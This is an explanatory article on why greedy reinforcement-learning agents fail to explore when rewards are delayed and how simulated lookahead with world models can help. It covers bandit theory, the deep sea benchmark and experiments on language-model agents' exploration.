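# Why greedy agents fail to explore when the payoff comes later, and how simulated lookahead can give them a reason to

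## Values, models and learning by acting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, identifies trial-and-error search and delayed reward in its opening chapter as the field's two most important distinguishing features. These features can conflict. If the benefit of a new action arrives only several steps later, the action looks worthless when the agent is choosing, and an agent that picks whichever action looks best will not try it and learn its real value.

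*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a draft chapter of the same textbook, describes three agents that learn to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left end of a barrier. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters open a gap at the right end, which creates a shorter route and leaves the old one unchanged. Two of the three agents never switched to the shorter route, because the old one still gave exactly the reward they expected and so gave them no reason to explore.

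### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some *state* $s$ (a square in the maze, say) and picks an *action* $a$. The environment responds with a new state $s'$ and a number, the *reward* $r$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

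The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, which is a different thing from collecting the largest reward on the next step. The *return* from time $t$ makes this precise:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A shorter route is therefore worth more than a longer one to the same goal, though sometimes only slightly.

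### Value and the Bellman equation

*Value* is the total future reward an agent expects, with later rewards discounted. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An asterisk marks the values under the best possible policy, and these satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

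$R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of landing in $s'$. In words, a state is worth whatever its best action brings at once, plus the discounted worth of the place where that action leads. The version for actions is

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Textbooks still build on these equations: *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives its learning algorithms from them.

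Murphy works through an example small enough to check by hand. Three states, 1, 2 and 3, stand in a column, and the agent can move up or down. Moving up from state 1 ends the episode with nothing. Moving down from state 3 ends it with a reward of 1. No other move brings any reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Working back from the goal:

$$V^*(3) = 1, \qquad V^*(2) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9, \qquad V^*(1) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

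The best action is "down" everywhere. "Up" from state 3 is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, because the agent can turn round afterwards, and "up" from state 2 is worth $0.9 \times 0.81$, or about 0.73. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$, only the last move into the goal has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, both moves from state 2 are worth 1, so the values no longer favour the direct route over the detour.

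Choosing is easy for an agent that has the right values. In state 1, it compares 0.81 for "down" with 0 for "up" and goes down, without having to consider the goal. A *greedy agent* always takes the action with the highest current value estimate. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's third chapter, states that any policy greedy with respect to the optimal values is itself optimal. A greedy agent can also plan for the long term, since its estimates may include rewards a hundred steps away. It goes wrong when its estimates are wrong and its own choices prevent them from being corrected.

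### Learning values from experience

In principle, one could solve the Bellman equation directly, since it is a system with one equation and one unknown per state. That requires enough computing power and knowledge of $R$ and $p$, which a learning agent does not have at the start. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving the equation for it would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day.

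Q-learning gets round the first obstacle by using experience in place of the unknown probabilities. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, described the method and proved that it works under certain conditions. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of a state and an action. It takes action $a$ in state $s$, sees the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and then changes one entry:

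$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The bracketed term is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with a single observed step in place of the average over all possible steps. The update leaves every other entry in the table unchanged, which causes much of the exploration problem.

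Murphy runs the method on the three-state column, with all estimates starting at zero and $\alpha = 1$, so each new observation replaces the old estimate. The agent is mostly greedy but now and then takes a random action.

| After episode | 1, up | 1, down | 2, up | 2, down | 3, up | 3, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
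| 4 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

The last row holds the true values. In the first episode the agent wanders between states 1 and 2 before it reaches the goal, and only the final move earns credit. In the second, the move from state 2 also earns credit, because it leads to a state that now has a positive value. The move down from state 1 earns credit only in the third episode. The agent had already made that move three times, but each update returned zero because the estimated value of the next state was still zero. Trying a good action once is therefore not always enough to raise its estimate.

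The table's entry for "3, up" stays at 0 for two episodes, although its true value is 0.81, because the agent has not tried that move. In the third episode the agent tries it, even though its estimates favor "down", which has a value of 1. A purely greedy agent would never try "up", so the entry would stay at 0. That would do no harm here, because "down" is better. But suppose state 1 had a third action that led straight to state 3. Its true value would be 0.9, higher than the 0.81 for walking down, but its entry in the table would be 0. A greedy agent that had already learned the walk would keep walking, because 0.81 is higher than 0.

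Watkins and Dayan's proof does not rule this out. It guarantees that the estimates converge to the true values if rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. They concede that the last condition may seem strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a stochastic environment under a weaker one. The theorem assumes thorough exploration and does not specify what would make an agent explore.

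Large problems need a neural network in place of the table. A network shares its parameters among many states, so updating the estimate for one state-action pair also changes the estimates for pairs the agent has never tried. The changed estimates may help or mislead the agent, but either way they are guesses based on other pairs, without any observation of the untried actions.

### Models and plans

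Q-learning is *model-free*, meaning that the agent learns the value of its actions without learning to predict their effects. A *model-based* agent also has a *model*, which predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. Some models list every possible outcome with its probability, while others generate one outcome at a time. For the sum of a dozen dice, the first kind would give the probability of every total, and the second would simulate one roll and return its total. The second kind is often much easier to build and is enough for simulation. When the model is a learned neural network, researchers usually call it a *world model*.

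A model predicts what would follow from an action but does not determine whether to take it. Planning is the computation that turns a model into a policy. The same division holds for agents built on language models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) separates the policy, which maps states to actions, from the world model, which maps a state and an action to the states that follow. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the world model is itself a language model. The agent picks a command, and the model predicts in text what the computer would return.

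An agent can have a sensible plan and a poor model. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke but does not foresee that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill.

### Real and simulated experience

*Real experience* comes from acting in the environment, and *simulated experience* comes from running the model. Qian and colleagues formalize this difference for present-day agents. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to apply it to the real environment or the world model. Applying it to the environment changes the real state, while applying it to the model returns a predicted next state and leaves the real state unchanged. Either result goes into the agent's record, so a simulated step can inform the next real one.

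The same learning rule can be applied to real and simulated steps. Dyna-Q, a simple design from the textbook's chapter on planning, applies the Q-learning update to each real step, stores the step in a model, and then applies the same update to a number of steps replayed from the model. In the chapter's test, a maze of 47 states, every agent took about 1,700 steps to finish the first episode because none had any information yet about where the goal was. After that, an agent without simulation needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. An agent with five simulated steps per real step needed about five episodes, and one with fifty needed three. However, Dyna-Q simulates only actions it has already taken in states it has already visited, so simulation spreads known rewards back along known paths faster but provides no information about the rest of the maze.

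Such savings matter for the usual reasons listed in *False Prophets* (2026), a paper on the security of world models: real environments can be expensive to set up and slow to reset, and some actions in them are irreversible. In a textbook example, a robot that collects empty cans receives a penalty of 3, as much as three cans are worth, each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. An agent with access to a computer may delete a file and get no message confirming the change. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) treats world models as a go-between that lets an agent test its options with little effort before it commits to one. In an illustration from Qian and colleagues, an agent locked in a room can try to break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent, and cannot undo either choice. It simulates both before moving and finds that the door will not give way and that the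 vent leads out.

### Two claims

The first claim is that greedy choice blocks exploration whose payoff is delayed. *Exploration* here means taking an action for what it may reveal or open up, even though another action has a higher estimate. Kaelbling (1996) points out in *Greedy Strategies* that greedy agents can fail even without delay, because a few unlucky early samples can make the best action look worse than a lesser one. The agent then stays with the lesser action and never discovers the mistake. Delay makes the problem harder because trying the right first step once may teach the agent nothing, as the first column of the chain suggests. Murphy notes that problems with rare rewards call for deep exploration, meaning exploration planned over several steps.

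Danihelka (2009) proposed in *Optimistic Simulated Exploration as an Incentive for Real Exploration* that simulation can give greedy agents the incentive to explore that they otherwise lack. If an agent can use its model to simulate an untried path to a reward, it can raise its estimate of the first step's value before taking that step, and greedy choice will then favour it.

This second claim holds only under certain conditions, and the maze with the new gap shows one of them. All three agents in that experiment planned with models. The two that missed the shortcut had models in which it did not exist, so extra planning only strengthened their preference for the old route and made them less likely to find the gap by chance. The third agent, which did find the shortcut, added a bonus to the simulated reward of any action it had not tried for a long time. The claim therefore depends heavily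 on what the model predicts, or the planner assumes, about actions the agent has not taken recently or has never taken.

Even a perfect model of its environment may not be enough if an agent uses it poorly. Qian and colleagues gave nine vision-language models, the newest from 2025, the option of simulating their moves in tasks such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Most of the models still did worse on average with the simulator than without it, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to when the agents chose to simulate, how they interpreted the results, and whether they acted on them.

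## Greedy choice and estimates that are never corrected

Researchers use the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after a row of slot machines, to study how greedy choice can fail even when payoffs are not delayed. The problem has a single state. In each round the agent picks one of several actions, or *arms*, and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, which is fixed but unknown to the agent. Researchers usually measure performance by *regret*, the total reward the agent has missed by not choosing the best arm every time. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds (linear regret), the agent keeps losing reward at the same average rate. If it grows more slowly (sublinear regret), the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

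### What a greedy agent maximises

People use the word "greedy" for agents that maximise three different things, and each of these agents can leave a good action untried.

An agent may maximise *immediate reward*, the reward it gets on the next step. Murphy's three-state column with $\gamma = 0$ is an example. In state 1, the agent has no preference between "up" and "down", even with a perfect model of the column.

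The agent may instead maximise *estimated long-run value*, $a_t = \arg\max_a Q(s_t,a)$, which makes it the greedy agent defined earlier. It fails when an estimate is wrong, as with the untried shortcut in the column, because it treats the starting entry of 0 as if it were based on evidence.

An agent may also maximise *expected return under its current beliefs*. It assigns a probability to each way the world might be and averages an action's value across them. This agent represents its uncertainty but averages it out before choosing. It therefore passes over an action that is probably poor but possibly excellent for one that is reliably decent, even if a few trials would reveal whether the first is poor or excellent. An agent that also counted what it would learn from a trial, and how that would improve its later choices, would no longer be greedy in any of these senses.

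In a bandit, immediate reward and long-run value favour the same arm, because every arm leads back to the same state. Any failure there must come from wrong or uncertain estimates. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, define the greedy algorithm for this setting exactly. The agent starts with some warm-up data, such as one reward from each arm. In every later round $t$ it fits a reward function to all the rewards it has seen, and then takes the arm that this function ranks highest:

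$$f_t = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{s<t} \big(f(a_s) - r_s\big)^2, \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a f_t(a)$$

The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the reward functions that the agent considers possible. If $\mathcal{F}$ allows any combination of rewards, $f_t(a)$ is the average reward from arm $a$ so far. The agent chooses an arm without considering how many observations support each estimate.

### A good arm lost to one failure

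Suppose arm A pays 0.5 every time, and the agent knows this. Arm B pays 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. Its chance of success is either 0.9 or 0.2, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Before any trial, B has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, so a greedy agent tries it. If B fails, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(0.9 \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{9}$$

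and B's expected reward drops to $\tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{8}{9} \times 0.2 \approx 0.28$. The agent switches to A. A's payments carry no news about B, so the 0.28 never changes and the agent never goes back.

| Results from B so far | Probability that B is the 0.9 arm | Expected reward of B | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| Failure | 0.11 | 0.28 | A, for good |
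| Success | 0.82 | 0.77 | B |
| Success, failure | 0.36 | 0.45 | A, for good |
| Success, success, failure | 0.72 | 0.70 | B |

If B is the 0.9 arm, the agent abandons it after the first try with probability 0.1 and after the second with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. If both tries succeed, a single later failure isn't enough to make the agent switch, and all later runs of failures together add only about one percentage point to the chance of abandoning B. The agent therefore abandons B about one time in five, and from then on it earns 0.5 per round instead of 0.9.

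The agent correctly calculates that, when the first try fails, B is the poor arm in eight cases out of nine. But trying a poor B once more lowers the expected reward by only 0.3, while giving up a good B lowers it by 0.4 in every remaining round. Greedy choice compares the two arms for the next round only, so the number of remaining rounds doesn't affect it.

The trap is simpler when the agent uses plain averages instead of probabilities. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes the classic case, in which rewards are 0 or 1 and the agent starts with one sample of each arm. Suppose the best arm returns 0 and the other returns 1. The best arm's average is then 0, while the other arm's average can fall but never reach 0, because it includes a 1, so the agent keeps choosing the worse arm forever.

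### Testing the premises

The lock-out requires that the agent underestimate an action, either because it has never tried it or because it had bad luck with it. It also requires that the agent avoid actions with low estimates and get data about an action only by trying it. Under these conditions, the agent never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Each condition fails in some settings.

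An obvious remedy for the low estimate is to start every untried action with a high one, but this guarantees only one trial. Arm B in the example started at 0.55, above A's 0.5, and the agent dropped it after one failure. A stronger remedy keeps the estimates optimistic after the first trial. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyses the effect of this in a model where a long line of customers each choose one of two products after reading all earlier reviews. No customer explores to help later ones, so together they behave like a single greedy agent. Optimistic customers rate each product at its average score plus a bonus of $\sqrt{\eta/n}$, where $n$ is the number of reviews and $\eta$ sets the degree of optimism.

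With no bonus, the customers are exactly greedy. If the two products are close in quality relative to the number $N_0$ of initial reviews for each, the probability that nobody ever picks the better one is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so a hundred times as many reviews reduces this bound only tenfold. When the products differ more, the bound falls quickly as $N_0$ grows. Optimism helps, but for any fixed $\eta$ the failure probability remains at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$ however many customers follow, so regret stays linear. To remove the failure, $\eta$ has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The rule then becomes UCB1 (*upper confidence bound*), a standard algorithm, and regret grows only logarithmically. Customers who are pessimistic about unfamiliar products do about as badly as those with no bonus. A minority of optimists helps everyone considerably, because the others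 can read their reviews.

A greedy agent avoids an arm only while that arm's estimate is lower than the best alternative's. If the favoured arm gives smaller rewards than expected, its average may drop below that of an arm the agent had given up, and the agent goes back to that arm. This could not happen in the example, because arm A gives a reward of exactly 0.5 every time.

Looking a few rounds ahead also gives an agent some reason to try an arm with a lower estimate, because it can use what it learns in the remaining rounds. In the 2026 model by Banihashem and colleagues, each customer makes a fixed number of choices in a row and plans them perfectly, using correct probabilities and accounting for how experiments could improve their own later choices. Each trial has a small cost, and customers may skip a round. For any fixed number of choices per customer, there is still a positive probability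 that customers abandon the better arm after a few trials, and expected regret is linear. Once early bad luck has pushed an arm's estimate low enough, each customer has too few rounds for another test to be worthwhile, and the next customer inherits the same low estimate.

### When greedy choice is enough

The remaining premise, that an agent can get data about an action only by trying it, fails whenever the agent knows how the arms are related. Suppose the example is changed so that A gives a reward of 0.5 if B is the good arm and 0.8 if B is the poor one. After one reward from A, the agent knows which kind of arm B is, so a greedy agent that starts with A will switch to B if B is the good arm.

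Slivkins and colleagues turned this observation into a complete test for problems with finitely many possible reward functions. They call a reward function a *decoy* if the arm it ranks best is not truly the best but has exactly the average reward the function predicts. An agent that believes a decoy plays that arm, gets the reward it expected, and has no reason to change its mind. In the original example, suppose B truly succeeds 90% of the time. The function in which A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.2 is then a decoy, because it ranks A best and A does average 0.5. If B truly succeeds 20% of the time, there is no decoy, because the only other possible function ranks B best, and playing B shows that function to be wrong. A problem without decoys is *self-identifiable*, which means that knowing the exact average reward of any inferior arm is enough to recognise it as inferior.

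The theorem has two halves. In a self-identifiable problem, greedy regret after $t$ rounds is at most

$$T_0 + (K/\Gamma)^2 \cdot O(\log t)$$

where $T_0$ is the number of warm-up rounds, $K$ the number of arms, and $\Gamma$ the smallest gap between the true function and any rival on an arm where the two differ. If a decoy exists and the agent starts with one sample per arm, there is some probability $p > 0$ that it plays the decoy's arm in every round for ever, so its expected regret is at least $p$ times the gap in reward times the number of rounds. That probability may be very small, since the guaranteed minimum shrinks exponentially as $K/\Gamma^2$ grows. Linear regret in theory can therefore mean a rare disaster in practice.

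Greedy choice succeeds in self-identifiable problems, but so does any algorithm that stops playing arms it has recognised as inferior. Such problems seem to be uncommon. Slivkins and colleagues examined bandits in which the rewards are linear in the arm's features, are polynomial, or change only gradually between neighbouring arms, and found decoys in almost all instances of each. The result extends to tasks with many steps, where whole policies take the place of arms. In the maze with the new gap, the outdated model was such a decoy, because its predictions for the old route were correct.

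Greedy agents are more likely to correct wrong estimates in *contextual* bandits, where the agent sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's medical record, and the best arm depends on it. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, studied the case in which arm $i$ pays $X^\top \beta_i$ plus noise, where $X$ is a list of numbers describing the patient and $\beta_i$ is unknown. Suppose the agent's current estimates wrongly favour arm 1 for most patients. If patients vary enough, arm 2 will still look better for some of them. The agent greedily gives those patients arm 2 and so learns about it.

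The exact condition, *covariate diversity*, requires a constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[X X^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0$$

The condition requires that the patients on one side of any dividing line through the origin still vary in every direction. The vector $u$ stands for the difference between the two estimates, so the condition covers whatever the agent may currently believe. A greedy agent with two arms therefore gives each one at least a fixed share of the patients, and these patients differ enough to estimate $\beta_i$ accurately. Given some standard technical assumptions, regret grows as $\log T$ over $T$ patients, the best rate any algorithm can reach. With more than two arms, or without diversity, Bastani and colleagues could prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability. They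 propose starting greedy, testing whether the estimates are converging as they should, and exploring only if they are not. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and others in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

Even slight diversity in the contexts can be enough for a greedy agent to learn. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the contexts and then added a little random noise to each. If all arms share one unknown vector $\beta$, a greedy agent with no initial data has sublinear regret, because a reward from any arm is evidence about all of them. If each arm has its own vector, the noise is not enough, because it makes observations of an arm more informative but cannot help with an arm that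 looks so bad that the agent never picks it. The agent then needs a *warm start*, a batch of initial observations for each arm, and they constructed simple cases in which too small a batch leads to linear regret with constant probability.

Greedy choice can also do well when there are very many arms. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with at least $\sqrt{T}$ arms for $T$ rounds, as when a shop has thousands of products to recommend. The greedy agent tries each arm once, then always takes the one with the best average. It wrongly discards many good arms, but if good arms are plentiful, at least one is likely to have an average that never falls below the others, and the agent settles on it. UCB, by contrast, spends many rounds checking arms that are slightly worse. For rewards of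 0 or 1, greedy regret with $k$ arms is of order $\max(k, T/k)$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate at $k = \sqrt{T}$. With more arms than that, the agent does best to use only a random subset of them.

In simulations by Bayati and colleagues, greedy choice on a random subset of arms beat every other method tested, including UCB. Jedor and Louëdec (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, reached similar conclusions for continuous and infinite sets of arms, and found that the theoretical disadvantage of greedy choice shrinks further over short time spans. These results depend on near-best arms being available, and a task in which only one sequence of steps leads to the reward has none.

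### Language models in bandit tasks

Language models increasingly act as agents that have to learn what works as they go. Calling one "greedy" describes a pattern in its choices, because it doesn't necessarily compute an average payoff for each action and pick the highest.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt described a room with coloured buttons and listed the model's past choices and rewards. Each model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each, and at each step it reasoned briefly in writing before choosing a button. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. After roughly the first ten steps, the models rarely tried a new button and kept returning to the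 best one found so far. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%.

Low coverage can be reasonable when there are few steps. By the $\sqrt{T}$ yardstick, 20 arms are many for 50 steps, since $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$. The 9B and 27B models finished the 20-button task with less regret than UCB, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short run.

Some repeated choices came from copying rather than greed. The researchers also wrote artificial histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times, regardless of its reward. The 2B model copied the most frequent action in as many as 96% of cases, which they call *frequency bias*. The 27B model did so in only 14% of cases, but it was still greedy, mostly taking the action with the best reward so far.

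A further experiment showed that the 27B model can work out the right choice and still not make it. The researchers asked the model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's value with it, and act on the result. Its written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

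*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap in a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, tested in a small grid world with a key and a locked door. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its preferences from its behaviour, then measured how much value each chosen move gave up, judged by those beliefs and preferences. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Because the model could see the whole grid, these results are evidence about how it acts on what it knows, not about how it explores.

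The evidence on reasoning is less encouraging for exploration itself. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mention exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. However, how strongly they stated that intention did not correlate with the rarity or novelty of their choices, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. Reasoning strengthened the models' tendency to stay close to what they had already tried, whereas it widened the search in the Gemma experiments. The tasks and models differ too much to say which result is typical.

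Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B and 9B Gemma models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, rewarding them for the payoffs they obtained. Regret fell for both, and the 2B model's coverage of ten buttons rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each untried button chosen raised coverage from about 50% to 70%. The simplest measure, trying every button once before the model made any choices, produced the largest gain. With that start, the 27B model came close to UCB without any fine-tuning. It could evidently choose well among buttons it had data on, but it did not try enough of them on its own to collect that data.

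The lock-out also appears when the arms are other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model delegated each arithmetic question to one of two peers, one with a 0.6 probability of answering correctly and the other with 0.5. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had picked each peer and how well that peer had done. In 30 trials of 50 rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, all three models usually fixed on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed there, so the better peer received nearly all of the 50 questions or nearly none. UCB favoured the better peer much more consistently.

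Always using the worse peer in this test loses only five correct answers in 50. The peers are also hard to tell apart. After 25 questions to each, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of about 0.14, larger than the true difference of 0.1, so even an agent that explored perfectly would often be unsure at the end. The telling result is that the models stopped testing long before the evidence could justify committing to one peer. In larger multi-agent tasks, Choi and colleagues found that prompting models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked worse than choosing peers at random. Letting a UCB-style algorithm choose improved both exploration and task performance.

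A language model's estimates for untried actions come partly from the actions' names, according to Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) in *Semantic Bandits*. They gave three newer models a bandit with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25. In the main comparison the rewards had no noise, so trying each arm once was enough to identify the best one. Only the labels varied. Some were random strings such as "f4tjo5", and others were words such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which either matched the arms' rewards or had the top and bottom labels swapped. The prompt in these runs identified the task as a bandit problem. The table gives regret on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

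| Agent | Matching rank labels | Random strings | Swapped rank labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| UCB1, which sees no labels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the arms were labelled with random strings, Qwen3 and Gemini explored about as well as UCB1. When the labels were swapped, Qwen3 and OLMo mostly stayed with the arm called "Highest", which gave a reward of 25, and avoided the one called "Lowest". The low estimate that kept them from trying "Lowest" came from its label. Gemini was less misled by the rank labels, but its regret reached 0.56 when it recommended clothes and the labels contradicted ordinary knowledge of what suits a customer. OLMo had trouble even with random strings when the prompt described farming or clothing and did not mention a bandit. Its regret was then 0.47,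 hardly better than the 0.5 of an agent that picks one arm at random and never switches. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so small differences mean little, and they did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

The models also explored much more when the researchers shifted all payments below zero without changing their order. The researchers suggest that the models judge a reward against the scale they expect from their training text. A greedy agent that gives untried arms an estimate of zero would behave the same way, since any arm that produced a loss would look worse than an untried one. Warning the models that labels might mislead increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a great deal. Both usually reduced regret when the labels were wrong and raised it when they were right.

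## When the payoff lies several steps away

In a bandit, trying a neglected arm once gives the agent a sample of that arm's reward. The first step of a longer path may give no reward, or even a small negative one, and the agent may also learn nothing from it, because it already knows where the step leads.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a row of seven states. The agent starts in the middle and can take three steps. It knows the effect of every move and the reward in every state except the rightmost. The leftmost state gives a small reward, and the five in between give none. The first step right therefore brings neither reward nor information. It makes sense only as part of a plan to go right all three times, because a single step left puts the rightmost state out of reach.

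### The deep sea grid

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses a larger version of this problem, now a standard test called "deep sea". The sea is a grid of $N$ by $N$ cells, and every episode starts in the top left corner. Each move takes the agent down one row and one column to the left or right (at the left edge, "left" goes straight down), so an episode lasts $N$ moves. A chest lies in the bottom right corner. To open it, the agent must move right on all $N$ moves of an episode, $N-1$ times to reach the corner and once more when it is there.

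Each step right along the diagonal gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, which adds up to $-0.01$ over the whole trip. Moving left gives a reward of 0. The chest holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$. Both are equally likely, and the contents are the same in every episode. The best policy is to go right every time if the chest holds treasure, for a total reward of 0.99 per episode, and to go left if it holds a bomb, for a total of 0.

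The agent knows all of these rules, but not what is in the chest or which of its two buttons means "right" in a given cell. The buttons' meanings vary from cell to cell, and pressing either button once reveals what both do in that cell.

The table gives the expected number of episodes that each method needs to learn the best policy.

| Method | How the agent chooses | Episodes needed | For $N = 50$ |
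|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for this grid | Goes right where it knows the button, guesses elsewhere | Order of $N$ | 25.5 on average, 50 at most |
| Optimistic | Plans as if the chest held treasure until it has looked | Order of $N$ | 50 at most |
| Randomised | Draws one plausible guess about the grid before each episode | Order of $N$ | About 100 |
| Dithering | Plans on averages, with random moves mixed in | Order of $2^N$ | About $1.13 \times 10^{15}$ |
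| Pure exploitation | Plans on averages | Infinite | Never learns |
| Myopic exploration | Seeks reward, or information from the next step only | Infinite | Never learns |

The optimal agent follows the diagonal as far as it knows the way and then guesses. A wrong guess ends the attempt but reveals the correct button for that cell, so the agent gets at least one cell further next time. About half its guesses are right, so it needs only about $N/2$ episodes on average. This strategy is specific to deep sea.

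The optimistic agent behaves the same way for a different reason. It assumes there is treasure, so it expects a net reward of 0.99 after the trip's 0.01 penalty, and it goes right whenever it can. The randomised agent draws treasure in about half its episodes and a bomb in the rest. It heads for the chest only when it draws treasure, so it takes about twice as long.

*Dithering* means exploring by adding random actions to an otherwise greedy policy. An agent that moves entirely at random opens the chest with probability $(1/2)^N$ per episode. For $N = 50$, it would need just over a quadrillion episodes on average, which would take about 36 years at a million episodes a second. (The paper says a quintillion episodes.) Most dithering agents would take even longer. The common *epsilon-greedy* rule takes a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise.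 On the diagonal, the greedy action is "left", because "right" carries a penalty. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that knows what the buttons in a cell do goes right only one time in twenty.

### Perfect plans that avoid the chest

The pure-exploitation agent has no shortage of foresight. Before each episode it builds a model from the averages of its beliefs, works out the best policy for that model exactly, and follows it. The planning horizon covers the whole episode, including the chest. But in the average model the chest is worth

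$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

and the trip costs 0.01. The plan to open the chest therefore has a value of $-0.01$, compared with 0 for going left. A longer horizon or a faster computer would give the same answer.

Osband and colleagues report in a table that this agent never learns, but in a sentence summarising the table they write that it needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes. The table is right, because the agent has only one chance to reach the chest by luck. In the first episode it does not know what the buttons do, so it presses them at random and reaches the chest with probability $2^{-N}$. From the second episode on, it knows the buttons in the starting cell and always uses them to go left. An average of $2^N$ episodes would require a new chance in every episode, which only a dithering agent has. *Delightful Exploration* (2026), which uses the same grid, also states that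 a purely greedy policy never finds the reward.

The myopic agent values information but fails because it looks for it only one step ahead. Once it knows what the buttons in the starting cell do, moving right from that cell incurs a penalty and reveals nothing new. The next cell on the diagonal has untried buttons, but the agent would learn about them only on the following move.

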